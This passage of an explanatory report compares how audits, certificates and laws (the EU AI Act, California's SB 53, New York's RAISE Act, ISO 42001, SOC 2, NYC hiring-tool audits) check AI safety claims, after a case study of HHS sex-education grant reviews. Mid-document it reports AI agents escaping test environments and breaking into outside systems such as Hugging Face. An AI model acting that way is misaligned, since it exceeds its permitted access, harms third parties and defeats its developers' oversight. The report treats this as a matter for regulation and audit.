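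The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) sent its next letter to California on 20 June, this time about gender identity. *PREP Noncompliance Letter to California* (2025) listed passages on the subject from four curricula and gave the state 60 days to remove them and anything similar. One passage defined gender identity as "your inner sense of your gender". Another told teachers to remind students that some men are born with female anatomy. ACF argued that the PREP law covers abstinence, contraception and a list of subjects that prepare teenagers for adulthood, and that "gender ideology" was unrelated to any of these. It acknowledged that it had approved the materials before, and said that the previous administration had been wrong to do so.

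ACF cancelled the accuracy review in a footnote. It said it had intended to check whether California's approach to biological sex was accurate, but no longer needed to because this content was outside the programme. On 19 August, California refused to make the changes, and ACF ended the grant two days later. In the announcement (HHS, 2025), Gradison said the administration would not allow taxpayers' money to be used "to indoctrinate children".

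ACF's position rests on a reasonable principle. Congress gives money for particular purposes, and an accurate lesson can still fall outside them. Some of the content ACF objected to contains no factual claims to check, such as an instruction in Delaware's materials to treat all participants with acceptance and respect, whatever their race, religion or gender identity.

But the principle only explains why ACF might not check the passages it wanted removed. California's students were also learning about condoms, pregnancy and infection, the programme's core subjects. ACF had the materials but cancelled the review without checking whether they were accurate on any of these subjects.

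### The states' lawsuit

ACF sent similar demands to the other PREP grantees in August 2025, and 16 states and the District of Columbia sued. California, which did not join the suit, had appealed to a board inside HHS. The board had not decided the case by late October.

The states argued that their programmes had to be medically accurate, complete and culturally appropriate, and that removing material on gender identity would make them less so. They said they included it partly to give transgender teenagers accurate information about sexual health. They stood to lose $35 million, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Washington v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Several also had their own laws requiring inclusive teaching or banning discrimination against transgender students.

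HHS argued in court that gender identity lay outside the "core medical and biological content" of education about sexual risk, and that leaving it out was therefore consistent with the accuracy requirement. It did not argue that the concept was medically inaccurate, so it was presenting a decision about scope as one about accuracy.

Aiken rejected the argument on 27 October 2025 and blocked HHS, while the case continued, from enforcing its demands on the states that had sued. Congress had required programmes that research shows can change behaviour, and the study of behaviour includes psychology and social science as well as biology. Aiken concluded that removing evidence-based references to gender identity conflicted with the requirement that teaching be accurate and complete, and that HHS had no authority to redefine that requirement.

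The ruling does not replace the review that ACF cancelled, because nobody went through the curricula statement by statement. Aiken was deciding whether the states were likely to win, and took the medical facts from a paediatric endocrinologist who testified for them. She remarked that HHS had pointed to no provision giving it authority "to determine what is medically accurate". The remark makes more sense if it is read narrowly, to mean that ACF can apply the definition Congress wrote but cannot replace it with another. Read literally, it would make it hard for ACF to review accuracy at all, since a reviewer has to decide whether each statement meets the standard.

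HHS appealed in December 2025. In January 2026 it asked Aiken for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. It argued that content must first fall within the programme's purpose, so the court did not need to consider accuracy if gender identity failed that test. The states asked for summary judgment in their favour and a permanent ban on the demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of 21 July 2026 records no ruling on either motion, and the appeal court had scheduled its hearing for 14 September.

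Either way, an auditor can avoid ACF's mistake by reporting scope and accuracy separately. An auditor who excludes some material as out of scope should still report whether the rest is accurate, or say that nobody tested it.

### References that nobody had opened

In June 2026 HHS itself published two funding notices containing claims with references that did not check out. The notices were for the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, a separate set of grants that Congress has funded since 2010. They required grantees to teach "body literacy", by which HHS meant an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited research in support.

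Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and the sex education organisation SIECUS sued. They filed a declaration by Kate Talmor, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). Talmor reported that two of the seven articles HHS cited appeared to be "completely made up". Three more were not in the journals HHS named, although articles with similar titles existed in other journals. Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that some of the studies appeared not to exist or not to support the claims HHS cited them for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not establish how the errors occurred.

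ACF's own 2008 procedure would have caught the problem at its second step. An analyst checking for references would have found them and passed the notices, but a health professional then trying to compare the text with its seven sources would have been unable to find five of them.

Checking whether a cited article supports a claim takes longer than checking whether it exists, because the reviewer has to read the article instead of just searching the journal for it. A reviewer with little time could at least search for every reference and then read a sample of the articles. An auditor who traces an AI developer's safety claims back to their evidence could do the same.

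On 19 August 2026 Cooper blocked HHS from carrying out the new policy while the case continued. Cooper ruled mainly on the grounds that HHS had made its requirements too vague to follow, ignored contrary evidence and not explained why it was changing its policy. The references were a small part of the reasoning. The ruling is preliminary and rests on a one-sided record, since HHS's lawyers said they could not fully discuss the merits at such short notice. Short notice is a fair excuse on the larger policy, but HHS could still have settled whether the references were real by producing the articles.

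The ruling also came too late for the organisations that were already teaching. HHS had ended nearly all of the programme's existing grants three days after it published the notices. Cooper declined to restore them for the time being because it was unclear whether the court had the power.

### Who decides what counts as accurate

A year earlier, in a July 2025 notice, HHS had also tried to define "medically accurate" for the teen pregnancy grants. The notice excluded "inaccurate information about methods of contraception" from the term, which is circular. It also excluded information that "denies the biological reality of sex", which would let HHS settle a disputed question by definition. Another federal judge set the notice aside that October, partly because it was so vague that grantees could not tell what would comply. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia,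 HHS still relied on the same understanding of the term when it ended the grants in June 2026.

King County, in Washington state, lost its grant partly because HHS said its programme failed to identify the risks of birth control, including headaches, bleeding changes, loss of bone density and "later infertility". Some of this criticism is fair, and Cooper accepted that giving teenagers full and accurate information about contraception could be a defensible policy. But SIECUS told the court that a large body of evidence contradicts the claim about infertility, which would mean HHS faulted the programme partly for leaving out a false statement. HHS did not rebut SIECUS's account of the evidence.

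An accuracy check can do harm if the people who run it can also decide what is true. HHS set the criteria, judged the curricula and paid the grants, and it had strong views on what the curricula should contain. The new notice for the programme's main grants also did not mention the evidence review, similar to expert peer review, that HHS had previously used to decide which programmes had proved effective.

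Congress's definition for PREP offers some protection because it refers reviewers to published research and the judgement of professional bodies. But professional bodies can be wrong, and HHS rejects the major medical associations' view on gender identity. Reviewers who work for the department also answer to officials who can narrow or cancel a review, as ACF did with California's. Outside reviewers would be harder to overrule, especially if they published each disputed statement beside the evidence for and against it.

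Setting the review questions in advance would also help. In April 2025 ACF announced that it would check whether PREP teaching was medically accurate and age appropriate. By June it was describing its review of California as an examination of how the state approached biological sex. If ACF had published its questions and criteria before it collected the curricula, the states could have pointed to the change and asked who would check the rest of the teaching.

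## Find out what an AI safety audit or certificate attests

An AI company can offer customers, insurers or regulators several kinds of safety assurance, such as an auditor's report, a certificate, a signature on a code of practice or a statement that it complies with a law. Anyone who receives one should first find the sentence that states the conclusion and work out which kind of check could support it. "The company has a procedure for testing its models" needs only a presence check, while "the company followed its procedure" needs a conduct check. "The company's test results are correct" needs an accuracy check, and "the company's safeguards have reduced misuse" needs an outcome evaluation.

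Few auditors write this plainly, so the reader may have to ask:

- Which standard did the auditor apply? If it was a list of subjects to cover, the auditor can conclude only that the company covered them.
- Who wrote the standard? A company that wrote its own may have set itself easy rules.
- What evidence did the auditor see? Policies, records and interviews all come from the company. An auditor who tested the model has independent results, although the company may have chosen which version to hand over.
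- Which models and dates does the conclusion cover? Developers replace models quickly, so a report from the spring may describe a model that nobody uses by the autumn.
- What did the auditor leave out? Possible gaps include the newest model, the company's own use of its models before release, and the outside firm whose computers store the weights.

The answers differ a good deal between the laws and certificates that AI developers now cite.

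### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks that these models pose. A Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. The Code is optional, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology.

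Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code agree to write a safety framework and to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, within five business days of confirming it. Before putting a model on the market, they also send the Office a report that gives "a detailed justification" of why the model's risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Signatories need to publish summaries of these documents only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may see much less than the Office does.

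At least once a year, signatories assess whether their own framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, and they record any breaches and the reasons for them. An honest developer could learn a lot from this, but anyone outside the company still has to rely on its word.

The Code comes closest to an accuracy check in its rules on outside evaluators, which the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises. Signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators assess each model, with access that can include the model's internal workings and a version with few safeguards. A developer can go without evaluators only if the model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if the developer made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

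After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Without these rules, readers outside the AI Office might see only the results that the developer chose to publish.

A signature on the Code shows that a developer has agreed to do these things, not that it has done them. A customer who is told that a developer follows the Code should ask who evaluated the particular model, and if nobody did, which exception the developer used.

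### What the Commission can test

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, and it can order a recall. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, it can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. Its testers can inspect and change the system's internal state during testing.

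The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would let it trace what the testers do. This makes it harder for the developer to see the test questions and adjust its model to them. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had a contract with the developer or one of its competitors in at least the previous twelve months.

A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it later finds that it relied on misleading information. The fine applies to what a developer tells the Commission, so to fine a developer for a false claim in a public system card, the Commission would probably have to show that the company had also broken another duty under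 the Act.

The AI Office needs staff as well as powers to test models. Shortly before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 people there worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. Forty people would be roughly three to eight per developer, if they did nothing else. The same experts had recommended 100 people for the office's safety unit.

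### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has begun to use its powers but has not announced any tests of a model. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations.

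Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's requests to leading developers cover external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Also in October, the Commission's panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

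On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed much less, saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

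It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it applies to incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, so signatories may have promised more than the Commission can enforce.

If the lawyers are right, a developer could truthfully say it complied with the Act even though one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Readers who care about such incidents should ask whether a statement of compliance covers testing and internal use.

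### California's SB 53

California's governor approved the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. The main duties it imposes are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Most apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these companies must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put these in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from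 internal use of its models.

An official could check a framework for the ten subjects much as ACF's staff checked curricula for 13 themes. One subject is the use of third parties to assess risks, but the company only has to describe its approach. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently report that and still comply. New York City, by contrast, requires independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools.

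But SB 53 also requires the company to follow its framework, so publishing a good procedure and ignoring it breaks the law. Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and the larger companies may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans aren't limited to the documents companies must publish, so they could apply to an interview or a blog post.

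SB 53 does not require any state agency to routinely test models or check system cards against company records. The attorney general can sue a company over a false statement, but someone has to discover it first, perhaps an employee, an outside researcher or the victim of an incident. The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could compare the two.

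The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million.

The same amendments added an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer might announce that its model can't help to make a biological weapon after testing only the model's general knowledge of microbiology. It may sincerely believe the announcement, like the charity director who trusts a textbook's claim that HIV passes through latex. California could still argue that drawing that conclusion from such a test was unreasonable. To win, the state would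 need an expert to show what a competent developer would have tested, which amounts to an accuracy check after the event.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), brought the law close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a developer that claimed compliance in 2026 was describing its preparations.

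New York's law covers the same ten subjects as California's but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. Its bans on misleading statements and its good-faith exception are nearly word for word the same. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster notes that the limits were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment.

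New York assigns more of the work to a particular body, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will review the reports of critical safety incidents that developers must submit within 72 hours, and it can adopt rules requiring developers to report or publish more. Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and help pay for the office. The law does not require the office to test models or check the results that developers publish.

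A reader should also check what counts as a critical safety incident. Under New York's definition, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other incidents count if they cause harm on a catastrophic scale, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not count unless one of these conditions applied. A developer whose models had hacked another company could therefore accurately state that it had reported every critical safety incident to New York, even if it had not reported the hack.

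### The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make outside checks compulsory nationwide. Developers do not have these duties now. The description below is based on the bill's text of 22 July 2026.

Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to determine whether they had "substantially complied" with their own safety frameworks. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would describe any significant departures from the framework. The audit would mainly check the developer's conduct. The developer would write the framework, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for it.

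Very large developers would also need a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. A developer would count as very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The verifier would report at least every six months and describe any significant limits on its access. The government could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which would bring the system closer to an accuracy check.

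The verifier's conclusion would still be partly a value judgement. The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could agree on every test result but disagree on whether a large benefit to medicine was worth a small chance of disaster.

The bill's ban on false statements by developers is narrower than California's. It applies to false statements that a developer "knowingly" makes in the report it must publish with each model. Like California's, it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A separate provision covers misstatements that the largest developers make to the government after an assessment. But the bill's fines could be much larger than California's, because each day a violation continued would count as a new violation, with a fine of up to $1 million.

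The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than New York's does. Loss of control of a model would count even if no one was hurt, so developers would probably have had to report the break-ins of summer 2026.

### Certificates for management and security

Companies also often cite certificates that no AI law requires. One is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it has policies on AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The auditor also looks for evidence that staff do these things. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

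That is a presence check with some checking of conduct. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and no test that it must pass. A company could assess risks through a well-run process and still underestimate what its model can do. Certified companies can also use different controls, if they justify leaving out any that the standard lists. A reader should ask for the list of controls, known as the statement of applicability, and for the scope of the certificate, which may cover only part of the company.

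A SOC 2 report is about how a company protects its systems and data. An accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add other categories, such as privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountants give an opinion on the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they also test samples of the company's records and give an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, often between three months and a year.

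A Type 2 report is therefore a stronger conduct check than a Type 1 report. The accountants might select some employees who left during the period and check that the company removed their access on time. They also give an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly, which is a limited accuracy check. Their work does not establish whether skilled hackers or a foreign government could steal a model's weights.

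The full report has details that a logo on a company's website leaves out. The accountants may have given a favourable opinion overall even though they found that some controls failed. The company may also have excluded suppliers from the audit, including the cloud provider that stores the model weights. A customer should read the list of failed tests and check whether the report covers the system that holds the models.

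Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor SOC 2 sets its own fine for lying to the auditor. A company that lied could lose its certificate or its favourable opinion, and might be liable to customers under contract or consumer law.

### Reviews of whether a developer follows its own framework

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent outsider assess whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework. The researchers expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also see drawbacks, including the expense, possible leaks of sensitive information and damage to the company's reputation.

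The company has to decide who does the review, what information they can use, how they judge compliance, how much to publish, what happens after a bad finding and when the review takes place. For each decision, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. Two companies could therefore both announce that they passed a compliance review, even if one company's reviewer read some documents and the other's spent weeks inspecting its systems.

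Such a reviewer could settle disputes like the one over Google's Gemini models. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promised new safety evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". For *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the newsletter Model Republic asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro model.

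The higher score does not show that Deep Think was more dangerous, since abstract puzzles do not test weapons knowledge. But Google's answer does not settle whether its promise applied to a new mode of an existing model. A compliance reviewer could have formed a view on that question by reading Google's internal test records. Model Republic notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a release.

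There is little public evidence that such reviews have taken place. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence on nine companies up to June 2026, credits Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits, but its summary of the companies' progress mentions no completed audit at any of them. It recommends that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta set up a way to audit its framework. A company may have commissioned a confidential review, so a customer should ask for the report itself and its date.

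A reviewer's conclusion also depends on which version of the framework applied. The institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger limits. A company that drops a pledge and then does what it had ruled out would pass a review under the new version. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change to their framework, so a reader can compare the versions and judge the company's reasons.

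Developers also use outsiders for work other than compliance reviews. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an assessor may repeat the developer's tests, review the developer's methods and reasoning, or test the model with methods of its own. An assessor may also provide expertise or extra staff for the developer's testing, which can be valuable even if it checks none of the developer's claims. The Forum acknowledges that even a careful review of methods can't catch a mistake in how the developer ran a test.

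The phrase "third-party testing" in a system card could refer to any of these. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Without such a label, readers have to ask what the third party did.

### How the regimes compare with the grant review

The table shows which checks each regime includes. ACF's review of curricula in 2006 is there for comparison.

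| Regime | Presence | Conduct | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF's 2006 curriculum review | Staff looked for 13 themes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office receives frameworks and model reports | Developers assess themselves yearly; the Commission can investigate | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions; the Commission can test models | Incident reports only |
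| California's SB 53 | Developers must publish set documents | Breaking one's own framework is illegal, but there is no routine check | False statements are illegal, but there is no routine check | Incident reports only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | As in California | As in California | Incident reports only |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Developers would publish set documents | Yearly outside audit | Licensed verifiers would judge safeguards at the largest developers | Incident reports only |
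| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Partly, from samples | No | No |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Yes | Yes, from samples over a set period | Only the company's description of its system | No |
| Framework compliance review | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design | No |

Incident reports do not amount to an outcome evaluation, because nobody estimates how many incidents would have happened without the safety programme.

California's and New York's requirements are the most similar to the grant review. Both states list the subjects a developer must cover, but neither routinely tests whether what the developer writes about them is true. A framework with danger thresholds set far too high would still cover the subject of thresholds, just as a false failure rate for contraceptives covered ACF's theme on pregnancy. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar weakness, although the auditor looks at more than documents.

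The comparison is weaker on liability. In 2006 ACF's applicants signed only a general statement that their data were correct, whereas California specifically bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and New York will from January 2027. These bans give lawyers at a large developer a reason to ask for evidence before the company publishes a claim. That reason is stronger if the company is likely to be caught. A $1 million fine would not much worry a company with billions in revenue, though a public finding that it had misled people about safety might worry it more.

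Both states also prohibit a developer from ignoring its own framework. The Commission can go further and examine a model itself instead of relying on the developer's description. But the Commission will learn nothing about a model from this power until its staff use it, just as ACF learned nothing about the accuracy of California's curricula by collecting them. A buyer who hears that a model is subject to the AI Act should ask whether the Commission has tested that model and what it found.

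## Recognise a developer that meets the standards without the substance

There are at least six ways a developer can pass a presence or conduct check without being safe. The table lists signs an auditor might notice. None of them proves bad faith, and an honest company may show several.

| How a weak programme passes | What an auditor might see |
|---|---|
| Its commitments are too vague to breach | Staff can't describe an event that would break them, or they give different answers |
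| The company rewrites a standard before it applies | The text changes as the company's models approach the old limit |
| The scope is narrow | The company decides what the standard covers and leaves out its riskiest model or use |
| A test is too weak to support the conclusion | The company used an easy version of the test, and other testers get more out of the same model |
| The company reports a result without a threshold | The company calls a score safe but names no score that would have been unsafe |
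| An auditor issues a certificate without doing the work | Different clients have identical results, nobody fails, and the auditor can't produce the data |

The public record of these problems is unusually full for hiring software, because New York City makes employers publish their audits and several groups of researchers have examined them.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers employers in the city that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results for people of different sexes and races, and then publish a summary. They must also tell applicants about the tool.

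The auditor calculates a group's "impact ratio" by dividing its selection rate by that of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, but this is a rule of thumb, and the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

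Few employers had published anything in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen applicant might. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice.

The researchers could not say that any of the roughly 95% of employers with no audit had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they do any of these things. Two companies with the same software can therefore have different duties, and outsiders can't tell which duties each company has. A missing audit might mean that the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, is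 still looking for an auditor or disliked the result. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law.

The results employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups, though this may have been because it had stopped using the tool.

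Employers have a motive to hide bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant sue for discrimination, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day. The evidence is consistent with employers publishing only favourable audits, but it comes mainly from what auditors remember, and nobody has collected the unpublished audits to compare them with the published ones.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger collection of 116 audits from the law's first 16 months and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is consistent with the nine in 386, because an audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

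More worryingly, Gerchick and colleagues found that in 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. In the worst case for a group, all of these applicants belong to it and the tool rejected every one. On that assumption, which the researchers consider unrealistic, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants instead have the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure falls to 28%, which is still a lot of published ratios that might have failed.

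The rules also let an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so its audit might contain little or no data from its own hiring. An audit can also exclude data from particular periods if the exclusion is noted in the published summary. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the auditor decides how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

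### The city's check on the audits

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office then examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary of the Comptroller's December 2025 report by the law firm DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that some of these cases concerned the quality of the audit or the independence of the auditor. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, carries out the audits that the law requires.

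The 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several. Even so, the gap between one and 17 is large for two reviews of the same material. The department's reviewers did not use its workbook for such investigations or consult the city's technology office, though they could have done both. The department also chose companies that had already published audits, so its review could not catch an employer that had published none.

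The department depended on complaints about those employers. The Comptroller's auditors tested this by calling the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found. The department was citing a low count that its methods would have produced whether or not violations were widespread, as HHS did when it wrote that ACF knew of only a few inaccuracies.

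The law has still changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the rules. It is unclear whether applicants gained, because no law makes employers publish the biases of the human recruiters who took over.

### Commitments that a developer can't break

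AI developers can similarly choose much of what outsiders examine. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that developers pay for outside tests of particular abilities and for security certificates. They found little evidence that anyone checks whether a company's wider controls work or whether it follows its safety framework. Outside checks also mostly leave out the company's own use of a model before release, when the model may have fewer safeguards.

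When an auditor examines a safety framework, the wording may leave little to check. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines a "High" capability as one that would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". An auditor doing a presence check would find this threshold, and one doing a conduct check would find that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had approved it. But two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the same test results showed a significant increase.

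Another passage commits OpenAI to even less. If the company determines that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide to monitor it", so OpenAI would comply whether or not it monitored the capability. The same assessment gave the company only 25% for outside validation of its risk models, because its own advisory group approves them.

An auditor can look for this problem before seeing any results by asking staff what event would breach each commitment. Staff can easily say that a release without a test would breach "we will test for biological risk before release", but they may be unable to name an event that would breach "we will keep risk at an acceptable level".

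Some vagueness is honest, because nobody knows exactly which score on a biology test marks the point where a model becomes dangerous, and a developer that picks a precise number may watch the wrong test. But a developer can still be specific about what it will do. For example, it could promise to bring in outside experts if a model beats specialists on a named test, without claiming that the model becomes dangerous at that score.

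The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for July 2026 found the problem across the industry. It recommended measurable thresholds to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. It also found uncertainty over who makes release decisions. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. At xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, the index found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

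A company with a weak framework may still be held accountable for what it tells customers. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X Corp. and the former xAI companies under consumer-protection law. According to *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026), the states allege that the companies told users their safeguards were effective while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. The states have yet to prove these allegations. Virginia's case rests on alleged misrepresentation and concealment, so it does not depend on whether anyone breached a safety framework. Oregon also challenges some of the companies' design choices as unconscionable.

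### Standards that change before they apply

The index is also the main evidence on rewritten standards. It records how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta retreated from their pledges to pause. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and the institute asked Anthropic in particular to reverse the change in version 3.0 of its policy.

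There is a serious argument for making such pledges conditional, because if one developer stops and the others carry on, a less careful company may release the same dangerous model a few months later. But a pledge with many conditions may never require anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option of a slowdown, but the institute points out that neither would move first, and that their proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

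The index shows that the companies weakened their pledges, but not that any did so because a model was about to cross a limit. To show that, an auditor would have to compare the dates of the drafts with the dates of internal test results. A change that staff first proposed a week after an alarming result would be more suspicious than one they had already discussed for a year.

Companies can also change the standard for a single test, which is harder to notice because the framework stays the same. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI developers' safety practices, describes an example in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered one set of biology questions a valid way to rule out danger, because its models had come to score too well on them. Its report on the next generation, Claude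 4, did not mention that judgement and said only that the models were below the threshold. Stein-Perlman accepts that some changes of this kind may be justified, but he objects that readers get no explanation and that only someone who had read both reports would notice the change.

### How far the AI Safety Index is a review of documents

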